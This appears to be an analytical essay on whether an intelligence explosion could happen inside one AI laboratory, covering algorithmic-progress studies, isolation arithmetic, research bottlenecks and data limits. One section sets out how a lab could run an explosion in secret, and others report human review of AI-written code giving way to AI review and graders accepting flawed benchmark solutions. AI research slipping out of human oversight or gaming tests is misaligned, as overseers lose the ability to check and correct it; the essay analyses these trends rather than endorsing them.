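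Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. He had the right ideas long before others did, yet his tools never made the team extraordinarily productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

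Engelbart's tools helped people do research but could not do it themselves, so his failure is weak evidence about automated researchers. Yudkowsky replied similarly that the team failed because its output did little to improve its own abilities.

Hanson (2011) argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the rare broad ones usually need many small ones to support them. Because intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he argues, improving it should take a great many contributions. He also says that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* extends the argument to larger systems, which should improve more smoothly because they have more parts. If developers also share standards and learn from one another's products, no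 single project gets far ahead.

One of the two premises of Yudkowsky's case was that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. His main evidence was that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet chimpanzees cannot do science. Hanson replied that culture explains the difference. In his view, language let people accumulate one another's discoveries, and culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it.

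The other premise was that AI systems would find it hard to trade improvements. Two programs that had each learned what an apple is would store the knowledge in incompatible forms, and a change to one program's code would rarely work in another. The gains would therefore stay with the system that made them and help it make more. He thought that even if AI systems learned to trade with one another, they would not wait for people, who think far more slowly.

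Hanson eventually reduced the disagreement to how much an AI's architecture, or basic design, matters and how quickly anyone can find better ones. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered far too little to take one project from obscurity to dominance. He asked what evidence there was that such insights would come in close succession.

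Hanson and Yudkowsky each made a prediction that now looks wrong. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models, which are built in roughly that way, have come much closer to it than Cyc, the database of hand-entered common sense that he admired. But they need enormous amounts of text, which supports his view that content matters. Yudkowsky expected that improvements would not spread between projects because their designs would be incompatible. Instead, nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, so a method that works at one laboratory has a good chance of working at another.

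Hanson's point about breadth also has less force against a software-driven explosion, which requires only AI that is very good at AI research.

### Many organisations or many agents

Hanson's explanation of human success has recent support. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with group size. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy. Evans et al. expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and think the picture of a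 single self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong.

This would support the claim that an explosion needs collective effort if it meant that many *organisations* had to take part, but Evans and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from inside individual AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that work through problems in writing before answering, produce something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different viewpoints. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results.

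All of this can happen in one company's data centre. A laboratory with millions of automated researchers would have a larger research community than any science has today. It could give them different roles, have some criticise the others and organise them into competing teams. The history of human institutions is also an imperfect guide, because people could not enlarge or copy their brains, so better organisation was one of the few ways they could become collectively more capable.

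Separate organisations may still offer more varied judgement than extra agents do. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them might all dismiss a good idea. Rival laboratories have different models and managers, so one may try an idea that another rejects. An isolated laboratory could imitate this by training several dissimilar models and giving the copies of each their own share of computing power, though this would leave fewer chips for its best model.

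Language models have also learned from the writing of people all over the world. A laboratory that closes itself off keeps what its models learned from that writing and loses only what others discover afterwards.

### A few large ideas

Evidence on past algorithms bears on Hanson's question about architecture. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They replaced parts of a small transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing power the model then needed.

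Most of the individual changes made less than a twofold difference in efficiency. Together, the changes tested, including the move to the transformer, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The benefits of two other changes grew with the amount of computing power. One was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, the gain from switching to an early transformer was 352-fold. The other change corrected how developers divided computing power between making models larger and training them on more text, a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else contributed a gain of about 2.6-fold, and the three multiply to a total of roughly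 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the correction made up 88% of the total.

This partly supports both sides of the debate. Architecture proved very powerful, as Yudkowsky thought. But one major architectural change in about a decade is hardly a rapid series, and its value depended on cheaper and more plentiful computing, as Hanson would have expected. Automated researchers might find such changes more often, though we can't infer that from past progress.

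Isolation is risky because the gains are concentrated in a few ideas. Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers at DeepMind, a Google company, published the correction to the scaling laws in 2022. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer and could read about the correction. If it had stopped following outside research in 2016, it would have lacked the transformer, the most valuable idea of the period, until its own staff found something comparable. Isolation may therefore do a laboratory very little harm in most years, but a great deal in a year when a rival publishes an idea that important.

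The study also suggests that fewer new ideas flow between laboratories than the headline figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern design but get more computing power each year. The models' algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the modern design is always twice as efficient as the transformer. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from running old ideas on more chips. A laboratory that lost contact with its rivals but still received chips would keep that part of the progress, while the isolated laboratory, whose stock of chips is fixed, would lose it.

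Large developers benefit most from such ideas, whoever invents them. They may also be the only ones able to recognise them, because a method that looks unimpressive on a small model can be excellent on a large one. A university group could propose an idea as important as the transformer without being able to show its value.

The exact factors are uncertain. The largest model in the main scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was tiny even by 2023 standards. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with scale would change the factor of 352 considerably. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, and the study covers only the period before developers began training models extensively to reason.

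### What the open-model lag shows

Ideas and abilities evidently spread quickly. Closed developers don't release their models and publish little about how they made them, yet Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anybody can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

The lag doesn't show how much the leaders depend on anyone else. Developers of open models may catch up by reading papers, hiring people from the leaders, training on leading models' outputs, or making the same discoveries independently. In the first three cases, the followers depend on the leaders. To measure how much the leaders depend on the followers, one would have to know how much more slowly the leaders would advance if the followers published nothing. This is hard to estimate because laboratories seldom disclose which of their methods came from outside.

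The figure also compares only models that people outside the company can use. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, the real gap would be larger, and followers could no longer learn from the model's answers.

Rapid imitation keeps developers close together only while progress is slow, because the same lag in months would leave a rival much further behind during an explosion. In the earlier 17-month example, software quality grows about 1.8-fold in the first four months and about 18-fold in the last four. A rival that stayed exactly four months behind would therefore fall from a little over half of the leader's software quality to little more than a twentieth.

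### The price of being cut off

Suppose a developer makes a share *s* of all the useful advances in its field and absorbs the rest from others. If it loses contact with them, its progress drops to *s* times the old pace. To get back to that pace, automation must multiply the output of its own research by

m = 1/s

A developer with *s* = 0.2 needs a fivefold increase, and one with *s* = 0.5 a twofold one. These shares are illustrative, because nobody outside a laboratory can observe the true figure.

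A lone AI is at the other extreme. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* imagines one human-level AI that can either improve itself or rely on the combined efforts of 30,000 people. Working alone, it would hardly improve. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year, until its own efforts could match outside progress. The same conclusion follows from the formula, since *s* is 1/30,000 and the AI would have to become 30,000 times as productive. But a laboratory running millions of such systems starts from a very different position.

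Diminishing returns increase the research labour a laboratory needs, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and ideas may become harder to find as software improves. If λ, which measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to research labour, is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the labour. The table shows how much automation must multiply the laboratory's research labour, excluding later growth from better software.

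| Assumption | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 5 times | 2 times |
| Researchers overlap (λ = 0.5) | 25 times | 4 times |
| Ideas also get harder to find (r = 0.7), after 18 months | 82 times | 13 times |

The last row assumes that software quality doubles every 4.5 months. If r were 1.39 instead of 0.7, the requirement would fall by more than half over the 18 months, because better software would supply more labour than the growing difficulty used up.

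Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones would meet the requirement in every row. Experiments are more likely to be the obstacle. If even unlimited labour could only double the pace, as at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the developer with *s* = 0.5 would barely make up for its isolation, and the one with *s* = 0.2 would still progress at less than half the old pace.

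The 17-month example starts at roughly the current pace of software progress, which includes everyone's ideas, so an isolated laboratory would start more slowly. Without an initial jump from automation, a laboratory with *s* = 0.5 would take about three years to reach ten times the current pace, and one with *s* = 0.2 would take nearly eight. An initial twofold jump in the first case, or a fivefold jump in the second, would restore the 17 months. The isolated laboratory therefore needs some of its gain from automation just to make up for losing its rivals' ideas, and whether the rest is enough for a fast explosion depends on the size of the initial jump.

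The simple formula probably overstates the loss. Laboratories duplicate much of one another's work, and a developer that missed a rival's discovery would often make it soon afterwards. It would also have a stock of published ideas it had never had time to try. But the history of the transformer shows that advances are not interchangeable, as *s* assumes.

Whether rivals also automate matters more than any of these corrections. Suppose automation multiplies a developer's own research tenfold. With *s* = 0.2, it advances at twice the old pace in isolation and at 2.8 times the old pace if it can still use the work of rivals who have not automated, so their ideas help but are no longer essential. If all the rivals have automated to the same degree and continue to share, however, they advance at ten times the old pace, and the isolated developer moves at only a fifth of their speed. A laboratory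 that automates well before the others can therefore do without their ideas, but one that automates at the same time could lose its place at the front if it works in isolation.

### An explosion in secret

A developer might close itself off to keep its lead, deter thieves or avoid government intervention. Automated research would make this easier. The company would probably have bought most of the chips before the explosion began, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running automated researchers. Relatively few people would need to know what the AI systems were doing. The company can also record everything its AI workers write, keep them off the internet and delete their memories, none of which it could do to human employees.

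The laboratory would not have to abandon its customers either. A company like Anthropic, where serving customers accounts for an estimated third of computing costs at most, could keep selling an older model as cover and devote the rest of its chips to research. Its published accounts would show heavy spending on computing, but this is normal in the industry.

A laboratory trying to keep an intelligence explosion secret would be most vulnerable to leaks from its own staff. Hundreds of employees already know how quickly their laboratory's models are improving, and moving many of them to other work at once would look suspicious. Some would talk to friends at other companies, and a foreign intelligence service might find out even if nobody talked. But after years of exaggerated claims about AI, outsiders might not believe a former employee who announced that the explosion had started, unless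 the employee had internal records or the model's own research results as proof. Keeping the secret for a few months therefore seems possible, but keeping it through a slow explosion lasting several years would be much harder.

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still read what others publish, so it loses few outside ideas at first. It would lose the improvements that other people make to its published methods, and it might find it harder to recruit researchers who want recognition for their work. Its secrecy mainly hurts its rivals, who may stop publishing too. If five equally productive laboratories were sharing everything, any one of them could stop without slowing itself down, provided the other four continued. If all five stopped, each would drop to a fifth of its former pace, or slow down less if they had been duplicating some discoveries.

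Laboratories are more tempted to stop sharing ideas when the prize is larger. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted that competitors are more likely to share information when they expect gradual rewards than when each wants to be first to a single great one. A developer that believed an explosion was near would therefore be less likely to share.

A laboratory's secrecy would also affect how many developers could complete an intelligence explosion. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that if projects share or license their algorithms, others can assemble an equally advanced AI whenever it is profitable, so a single winner is unlikely. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the most advanced one could gain a substantial advantage over the next. Hanson's forecast of distributed progress therefore depends partly on laboratories continuing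 to leak or share their algorithms, and they would have the most reason to prevent that just as an explosion began.

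## Delays inside the laboratories

A laboratory with enough chips, money and ideas can still be slow. Some delays are technical, because one step cannot start until another finishes, as when researchers have to wait for a model's training to end before they can test it. Others are organisational, because somebody has to choose the experiment, review the code or approve the release. More outside effort would remove few of these delays, so they are not direct evidence that an explosion needs many actors. But they could make a takeoff too slow to count as fast, and the laboratory would then need power and money for longer.

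### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90% of it 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a day, while giving it half of the remaining work would save almost five.

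| Share of the work that runs 100 times as fast | Length of a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 95% | 6.0 days | 17 times |
| 97.5% | 3.5 days | 29 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times |

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit its speed, whether that 5% is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. Amdahl's law supports this, but it sets a high limit. With 5% of the work at human speed, research could still run up to 20 times as fast, and at that speed a year of progress would take less than three weeks. People would have to keep doing a much larger share of the work to rule out an explosion.

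Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow part stays the same size. If people review one project while AI works on the next, the delays overlap, and progress is limited by how many projects people can review in a week. The slow part can also grow, because faster coding produces more code to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

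### Training runs and queues

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant technical delay. A run can currently take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence on how much such processes would hold back an intelligence explosion.

In the earlier 17-month example, better software helps with research as soon as somebody invents it. This is unrealistic if a training run takes three months, because a model that finished training in month 17 would use methods from month 14, when software quality was only about a tenth as high. The laboratory would also have time for only five such runs in a row.

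Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this delay. A laboratory can keep improving one model after its initial training, and more efficient methods can bring a new model to a given level with less training. But if a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips also can't avoid the delay by starting several large runs at once, since each would get fewer chips and take longer.

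Smaller experiments also involve waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an AI agent that worked on model design for several weeks. About 90% of that time went on training or waiting in a queue for chips, so an agent that thought infinitely fast would have finished only about 10% sooner. However, the agent ran one job at a time, and a laboratory with spare chips could have run many of its experiments in parallel.

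### Ord on the time between rounds

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how such waits change the shape of the growth curve. Standard models treat improvement as continuous, but Ord divides it into rounds. In each round, AI helps produce a better version of itself or its tools. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

Some models of an intelligence explosion have a *singularity*, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, a singularity requires capability to grow without limit and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Infinitely many fit if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if rounds have a minimum length, however much each one achieves.

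Ord discusses an older example by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster and runs on the computers it improves. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years as at the start, and their speed then doubles every three months.

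Ord thinks rounds of AI improvement very likely have a minimum length. A round that only rewrites the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, could take seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of an AI system, and he expects that improving it alone would soon stop helping. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography could take decades.

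If each round also improves capability by the same proportion, Ord expects progress to speed up while AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit. If each round instead improved capability by a larger proportion than the last, growth would keep speeding up even with rounds of fixed length, though it would never become infinite.

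None of this rules out an explosion in the sense used here. Ord himself points out that AI research at a constant ten times the human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year. The longer each round of improvement takes, the more it would have to achieve. Software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, so ten times today's pace would mean nearly 27 doublings a year. With a new generation every three months, each would have to improve software about 100-fold. Monthly generations would each need about a 4.7-fold improvement, and weekly ones only 43%. Improvements that can go into use within a week therefore matter far more to a fast takeoff than the models with continuous growth imply.

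Ord's analysis also weakens the evidence from the returns to research, *r*. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how research responds over the whole course of development, so measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude one. He treats a high return over some period as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably".

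### How many researchers can work at once

Even if rounds are short, a laboratory may be unable to use all its automated researchers. The usual models assume that doubling their number always speeds progress by the same proportion. Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

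Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how much research labour a laboratory can use at once. He calls whatever raises this limit *parallelization technology*. It includes simulators that let engineers test many designs simultaneously and systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research labour is then the smaller of two quantities, the labour available and the labour the laboratory can coordinate. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises:

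- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Adding this limit to the equations of Chan and colleagues, which neither they nor Trammell do, gives a rough estimate of its effect. With their average *r* of 1.39, progress accelerates only if the limit grows at least 72% as fast as software quality. If the limit applied from the start and grew 85% as fast as software quality, progress would take nearly three years to become ten times as fast, instead of 17 months.

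Trammell argues that AI might do better than people because new copies of a model need no training, can share experiment logs and code directly, and won't leave to found a competitor. He therefore expects that replacing people with machines could greatly raise the limit once, but not remove it. More intelligent researchers could also speed up progress even if their number stayed the same. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he treats the limit as unmeasured. One could measure it by giving different-sized groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

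### Lambert's frictions

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction uses up much of the gain. He starts from the *complexity brake*, an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, and cited the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900.

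The complexity brake is a form of diminishing returns, which the equations already include. Patents per person measure how productive human inventors were, but the dispute is about what happens when better technology enlarges the research workforce. Allen's argument therefore explains why progress might need ever more researchers, but it doesn't show that automation couldn't supply them.

Lambert adds three more specific frictions.

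**Narrow research tasks.** AI agents are good at improving one measurable result, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making the model worse elsewhere. Lambert estimates that in training after pretraining, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement when he was a doctoral student about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, but it never changed his job. He thinks today's AI will do more than AutoML did, and he expects it to automate basic model research. His main doubt is whether it will find new paradigms. This doubt is serious because Gundlach and colleagues found that a few large ideas produced most past gains in efficiency.

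One researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. If AI could set tasks well, the shortage of people to set them would end, but the models would still be similar. Lambert expects AI systems to run into the same coordination problem, which is close to Trammell's limit.

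People decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts that they would give fully autonomous AI systems computing power worth billions of dollars. He calls this friction minor. It might become more important later, because leaders could keep making these decisions themselves even once AI can make them better and faster.

Lambert's argument is strongest for today's laboratories, where people still choose the tasks and experiments, and weaker for a laboratory that has automated those choices too. Technologik replies that finding a way round a bottleneck itself takes time. In the 1990s, India's drug industry invented much cheaper ways of making medicines, but it needed years of testing, regulatory work and adaptation before they changed the industry.

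### What happened when programmers got AI

Software companies record each step between writing code and releasing it, so their records can show how much organisations slow down the gains from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double the number of accepted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the code, per engineer within twelve months.

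The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use, reaching about double after nine months. Across the company, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' preferred estimate of the gain linked to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

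Review could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The company responded mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though this measure misses slower damage. Output took ten months to double, which would be more than half of a 17-month takeoff. But the company needed much less time to hand most of the checking to AI.

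The study covers only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and no random assignment, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. It also counts pull requests, which measure activity rather than discoveries. It therefore provides little evidence about how quickly AI could improve AI, and more about how people adapt to a new tool, a delay that a laboratory would avoid if it had replaced its researchers with AI.

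AI developers may be relaxing human review as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. A small number of very active contributors account for this gap, which disappears when every contributor counts equally. Public code may be a poor guide to the private code that laboratories use for training.

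Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what reaches users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
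| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from AI shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so extra AI output helps little without extra human effort. If the two had equal weight at one stage, unlimited AI output alone would raise that stage's result by only about 26%. They also found more new apps in several large app stores, but no increase in total use.

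These figures come from production in which people worked at the later stages, so the estimate would not apply to a stage that AI took over completely. A release also depends on whether its developer thinks anybody wants it. An AI laboratory can use a better training method internally without packaging it for customers, which avoids some of the losses between code and releases, but it still has to find out whether the method works.

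### What the developers measure

The most direct evidence is what the laboratories report about themselves. Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

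OpenAI still depends on people to run this work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes researchers deciding what needs to be done and several agents each doing a limited part of it. The company's figures for agent work therefore measure how much work it delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

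Even if all these numbers are right, research may not have become much faster. If the 26% at Anthropic corresponds to 26% of the time that research takes, and AI now does that part instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, but we cannot tell how much higher from the share that AI completes. Surveys of staff are not a reliable substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticises the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

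The reply to the sceptic is that developers have the most reason to automate whatever is still slow. In the 100-day project, AI's share takes less than a day and the human share takes ten, so almost all further savings must come from the human share. If the 74% left at Anthropic halved every five months, a purely hypothetical rate, the maximum speed-up would be 2.7 times in January 2027, 5.4 in June and nearly 11 in November. Most of the acceleration would come at the end, so modest gains today are consistent with a large speed-up later. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case the sceptic would be right for much longer.

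A developer may also decide to keep people in charge. The Decoder describes a scenario in which people still set the direction, but 100 of them produce as much as 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. People could then do at most 1% of the work themselves, which might be enough to set the direction but would not be enough to read most of the code.

### Steps instead of a smooth curve

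Adding Ord's rounds to the 17-month example could more than double the time the laboratory takes to reach a tenfold pace. Suppose better software helps with research only when a new model arrives, while researchers go on collecting ideas for the next one. With a new model every month, the laboratory takes about two years instead of 17 months. With one every three months, it takes a little over three years. If people need another month to test and approve each model before it can start work, it takes about four years, because the extra month recurs in every round.

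In this calculation, progress jumps when a new model starts work, then slows as that model uses up the easier ideas. The calculation probably overstates the delay, since a laboratory can immediately adopt more efficient ways of running its existing model and can improve the model between large training runs. However, it leaves out Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work together.

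Technical delays are more likely to postpone an explosion and break it into steps than to prevent one. Organisational delays could prevent one if people kept doing a large part of the work, but a company studied by He and colleagues dropped much of its human review within months, once the review got in the way. A laboratory that believed its rivals were close behind would be under more pressure to do the same.

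A delay of this size would make outsiders more important. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic could run its current chips for about 3.4 years without customers or new investment. That is long enough for a takeoff with a new model every three months, but not if approval adds a month to each model.

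## Whether the wider economy must take part

Customers pay an AI laboratory, and they may also show its researchers whether AI works outside the laboratory, which the researchers cannot find out on their own. If AI can learn most jobs only by doing them, a developer would need many companies, hospitals and government offices to let its systems try. A fast intelligence explosion might then depend on wide adoption, no matter how many chips the developer owned.

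### Capability and effects

A takeoff in *capability* is rapid growth in what AI systems can do. A takeoff in *effects* is rapid change in the economy as people put those systems to work. Capability could take off without the effects. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in terms of capability, and they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to find specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations.

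In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of these implies any of the others.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* applies a similar distinction to two forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while in *AI as Normal Technology*, progress comes from feedback between research and everyday use.

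The claim that an explosion needs many actors is about capability, so slow effects from AI support it only if they also slow capability growth. The answer also depends on how broad the capability has to be. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. Years of progress within months in a few such fields could still meet their definition of an explosion, though a much narrower one than most people imagine.

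### Getting better only at the tests

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to a laboratory that improves AI without outside contact. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. His argument has five steps:

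1. AI becomes good at the tasks it practises.
2. Developers lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data.
5. Developers must therefore get the data by putting AI to work in the economy.

Reed's evidence for the first step is that AI has uneven abilities. It can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on each exercise, to fix a single weakness in a leading model. He argues that if practice on one task improved all the others, developers would not need to fix weaknesses one by one.

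The reason for the second step is that the internet's text, though plentiful, mostly describes work without recording how anybody did it. Reed compares training on it to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself.

One argument against simulation is that a laboratory that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right things. For example, on SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed also borrows an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information, such as which product people will prefer, doesn't exist until they choose, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

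The SWE-bench figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If maintainers always rejected half of the solutions that the benchmark accepts, a rise in the score from 60% to 80% would still mean that usable solutions rose from 30% to 40%. The score becomes misleading as a target if the rejected share grows as models train for the benchmark, and the figure does not show whether that happens.

Self-driving cars are a better example for Reed's side. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety limited how quickly developers could expand the trials, so development took more than two decades. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, quotes this example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. The team points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10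 or 20 hours at the wheel. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns too little from each example, which better algorithms could change.

That greatly reduces how much help a laboratory would need, though it does not fully answer Reed, because the teenager still needs a real road. An AI that could learn a job from 20 hours of practice could get that practice at a few cooperative firms, or at a business the laboratory ran itself. Reed considers such a business, with workers who wear cameras and motion sensors, but expects this approach to be slow and expensive. His argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that AI needs contact with the world than to the claim that it needs the whole economy to take part.

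A laboratory might instead try to invent a method that lets AI learn any job quickly after release. Reed doubts that the laboratory could recognise such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. It could run a partial test by keeping whole subjects out of a model's training and measuring how quickly the model then learned them. But it could do this only with subjects it already had good data on, and a method that passed might still fail at negotiation or management.

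### Where a laboratory can check the answer itself

Chan and colleagues agree that data could limit progress, but think this depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research is similar, since agents can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive evidence from the physical world.

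The table extends this contrast to other kinds of work. The waiting times are rough judgements.

| Field | What shows whether an answer is good | Usual wait | Can one laboratory do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A known answer or a proof checker | Seconds to hours | Yes |
| AI research | An experiment on the laboratory's chips | Hours to months | Yes |
| Software for customers | Automatic tests, then users | Minutes for tests, months for users | Partly |
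| Running a business | Customers and profits | Months to years | Only by running one |
| Medicine | Trials with patients | Years | No |

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI can improve where answers are easy to check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish the best models.

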